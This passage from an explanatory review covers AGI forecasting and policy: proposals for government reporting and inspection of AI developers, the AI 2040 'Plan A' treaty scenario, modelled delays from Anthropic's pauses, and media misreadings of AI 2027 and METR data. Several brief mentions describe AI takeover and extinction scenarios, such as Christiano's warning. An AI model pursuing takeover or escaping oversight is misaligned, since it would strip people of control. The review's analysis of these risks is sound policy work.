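Their most urgent request is for information. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so research could become largely automated without outsiders noticing. California, New York and the European Union already require or encourage some reporting by AI developers. Chan and colleagues say these rules either don't adequately cover AI's use in AI research or don't specify what companies should measure. They suggest that companies send governments and auditors standard reports on how much research AI does,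 how fast algorithms are improving and who oversees the systems involved. Governments could also place inspectors inside companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants.

They also want governments to develop ways to slow or steer the process. A company might have to meet safety requirements before continuing, or keep its models' abilities from increasing by more than a set amount in a given period. Officials could learn to halt particular workloads in a data centre and to check whether another country was keeping to an agreement. These powers would also be dangerous, since a government could, for example, use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favoured.

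Finally, Chan and colleagues propose preparing for the consequences with emergency plans, faster AI-assisted decision-making, and stronger defences against biological attacks. They also want safeguards on the government's own use of AI, because whoever controls much better systems than everyone else could escape the usual checks on power. These measures take years to set up, so waiting for proof of an intelligence explosion would leave too little time.

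Company employees rarely ask governments to inspect their own employers, which gives the paper some weight. But most of its proposals are things policymakers "should consider", and people can sign them without agreeing on any one law. Rules that applied to every leading developer would also keep a cautious company from falling behind its rivals, so the request isn't necessarily against the companies' interests.

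### From prediction to recommendation

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* was "not a recommendation or exhortation". Their next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), does recommend a course of action for governments, which they call Plan A. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

The delay is meant to give people time to make AI safe and to keep any one group from controlling it. Under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each side accepts that the other could destroy its computing power. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should reveal "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work.

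A podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and security, treated the Plan A scenario as a policy roadmap. It called the method "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a proposal by working out in detail how it would unfold. For a treaty, this can expose gaps in the plan, such as who inspects which data centre and what happens after a violation. But whoever writes the scenario also chooses how the other parties behave, and Plan A depends on two rival governments cooperating for a decade. Kokotajlo accepted that his audience was "probably not going to listen" but thought the right policy was still worth recommending.

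The same people now forecast AI progress and campaign to slow it, so a reader might suspect them of favouring early dates to make their proposals look urgent. In December 2025, while working on the plan, they moved their forecasts to later dates, which is somewhat reassuring. But a forecaster who already believes in the danger may still find evidence of fast progress more convincing, without meaning to mislead anyone.

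Forecasters who disagree about dates can still agree that a plan is needed. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Kokotajlo together with Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. They agreed that either figure was high enough to need a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a treaty.

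### How much time a pause would buy

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what these measures would achieve. A day later, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) did the same for superintelligence.

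| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automated AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
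| 60- to 90-day wait | Automated AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Lifland's figures are medians, and those for the waits assume that Anthropic or the whole industry keeps to them throughout takeoff. The training delay gains about one day for every 17 days that Anthropic waits, because its researchers keep looking for better methods in the meantime. A waiting period gains more time because it applies to every new model and the delays add up, but research still continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing could gain "an extra year or two", while a 60-day wait would gain about four months.

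Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. All the figures come from one model, so Gould and Bostock's work extends Lifland's estimates but doesn't check them independently. If progress depends more on large training runs than the model assumes, delaying a run would matter more. Anthropic also wants the six weeks partly for work on security and alignment, which a count of days doesn't measure.

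These estimates answer the kind of conditional question that Sarma and colleagues recommend. People who distrust the model's date for superintelligence can still use the estimates to compare policies, because an error in the date may affect the versions with and without a pause in similar ways. It won't always do so, since a 60-day wait matters more in a six-month takeoff than in a ten-year one.

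### How *AI 2027* reached the public

Kokotajlo and colleagues promoted the scenario in interviews as much as through the text. Kokotajlo and Alexander discussed it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and the interview with Douthat followed within weeks. 80,000 Hours later turned it into a video that millions of people watched. The website offers the scenario as text, audio and video, and the group promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

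The story was easier to pass on than the forecast behind it. Listeners could remember the company, the theft by China and the year 2027, but the forecasters' later medians and their disagreements with one another were harder to fit into an interview. One headline on Douthat's piece was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, complains that the podcasts most popular with technology investors and officials wouldn't let him reply. He thinks the White House took its ideas about AI from these podcasts and built national policy on a fantasy. He reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry when Kokotajlo's dates moved later. This suggests that a senior official had followed the forecast closely, but it doesn't show which policy, if any, would have been different without it.

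The wider public doesn't seem to have adopted the scenario's timeline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, a year after the scenario came out, the public's median date for AI that can reliably do eight-hour tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts'.

### Later medians reported as a retreat

After the AI Futures Project released its new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. The Guardian opened its story by saying he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and the Irish Examiner reprinted it as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The revised date was for AI that can code without help. In the scenario, human extinction comes years later, and in only one of the two endings.

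In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists errors in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. All four compared the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with a median from the new model. They also attributed the results on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although the website used Lifland's later estimates by default.

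| Comparison | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians for automated coding | 2028 | Late 2029 |
| Lifland's medians for automated coding | 2030 | Early 2032 |
| Most likely year against Lifland's new median | 2027 | Early 2032 |

The newspapers correctly reported that both forecasters had moved their dates later. The shift was about two years, but comparing the old most likely year with the new median could make it look like five. The project accepts some of the blame because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year, and it changed its website to show Kokotajlo's estimates first.

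Specialists can make the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues, citing the clarification, say Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. His median for AGI-like systems was about 2030 at the end of 2025, but it was not 2027 when *AI 2027* came out.

Marcus took the new dates as proof that the scenario had never rested on sound analysis, and wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was November 2027. His forecast had moved two years later and then two years earlier, which makes it a poor basis for claiming victory or raising an alarm.

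### METR in the news

METR's graph of time horizons has had a similar problem. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that people often misread the graph because its measures are complicated. A horizon of 16 hours means that an AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. The most natural misreading is that the AI can work for 16 hours, which makes AI seem slower than it is, and more reliable because it leaves out the failures.

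Careful writers can encourage this without meaning to. Sarma and colleagues define the measure as "the duration of tasks AI agents can complete autonomously", which omits the human and the success rate. Newsroom America writes that tasks on the original graph doubled in length every four months. The original figure was seven months, and the four-month figure came from METR's update in January 2026.

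METR's November report on Anthropic was harder to misunderstand because its main finding was short enough for a headline. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, which is accurate but omits METR's wide range of uncertainty. Newsroom America wrote that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, although METR attributed only part of the acceleration to AI. The error is small, but it matters because takeoff forecasts depend on how much AI itself contributes to the acceleration.

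Newsroom America reported both the study's heavy redactions and the models' failures at tasks that need judgement. Commentators went further than the news reports. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several people moving their timelines earlier in the following two weeks. Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic test for slow takeoff, warned that AI could take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause. Many others remained sceptical.

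Coverage of AI risk often mixes these forecasts with vaguer ones. The Axios article that cited the International AI Safety Report also listed people's estimates of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. They ranged from less likely than nuclear war to 99.99 percent, and most didn't include a date or define catastrophe. Hinton, who estimated 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone giving such a number was "really just making a wild guess".

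### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast of AGI might affect how AGI develops. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which Gordon Moore called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It began as his observation about the pace of progress in computer chips. The semiconductor industry then built its plans around it, and companies worked to keep up because they expected their competitors to do the same.

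AGI forecasts could work in the same way by attracting money. Marcus calls *AI 2027* practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, but he doesn't name an investor it convinced. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within about five years before the scenario came out, so investors could already hear the same message from the companies.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. Aschenbrenner then started an investment fund with the same name, which held more than $1.5 billion by 2025. The essay clearly helped to attract that money. It is less clear whether the money sped up AI, because a company receives nothing when investors buy its existing shares from other shareholders.

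Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of how investors respond to news of faster or slower AI development. In late November 2026, weeks after METR found that the company's progress had doubled, the shares fell below the price at which Anthropic had first sold them. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that they rose about 8 percent on the day Amodei announced the training delay. Many things move a share price, but investors didn't obviously reward news of acceleration or punish news of restraint.

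Forecasts could also hasten a race between countries. If a government believes that a small lead in AI could soon become decisive, it has a reason to go faster, and Chan and colleagues warn that its rivals might threaten or take action first. Vance's answer about China fits this pattern, since he took the danger seriously and still saw a reason not to stop. But American officials had treated technology as a contest with China for years before *AI 2027*, and Vance might have said the same without reading it.

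The evidence that forecasts prompt restraint is somewhat stronger, since people calling for a slowdown cite them openly. Anthropic's delay is the most concrete case, but the timing makes the cause uncertain. Amodei published his first essay on pacing in mid-September, seven weeks before METR's report, and Anthropic had its own estimate of the acceleration by August, so it didn't need METR's. The report may have added public pressure, and Amodei's proposals for inspectors and waiting periods resemble ideas that outside researchers had already suggested, but this doesn't show that Anthropic would have acted differently without the outside work.

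Even a modest effect creates a problem for the forecaster. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2030 is 60 percent if nobody slows development and 10 percent if governments do, and that governments have a 30 percent chance of acting:

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

If publishing the forecast frightens governments enough to raise their chance of acting to 50 percent, the chance of AGI by 2030 falls to 35 percent. The published figure of 45 percent, though correct when the forecaster calculated it, is then too high. A forecast that started a race would instead make AGI by 2030 more likely.

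Forecasters can avoid this by publishing the 60 percent and the 10 percent separately. Lifland and colleagues do half of this when they forecast dates on the assumption that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. A political reaction can't make such a forecast wrong, but it can make it impossible to check, because after a slowdown nobody will observe how fast AI would otherwise have improved.

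Kokotajlo told the senators that if Anthropic and OpenAI were really showing restraint, the data would show their progress towards automated research slowing. Progress could also slow because improvements had become harder to find. Outsiders could distinguish between these explanations only if they knew how much computing power and labour the companies were still putting into research.
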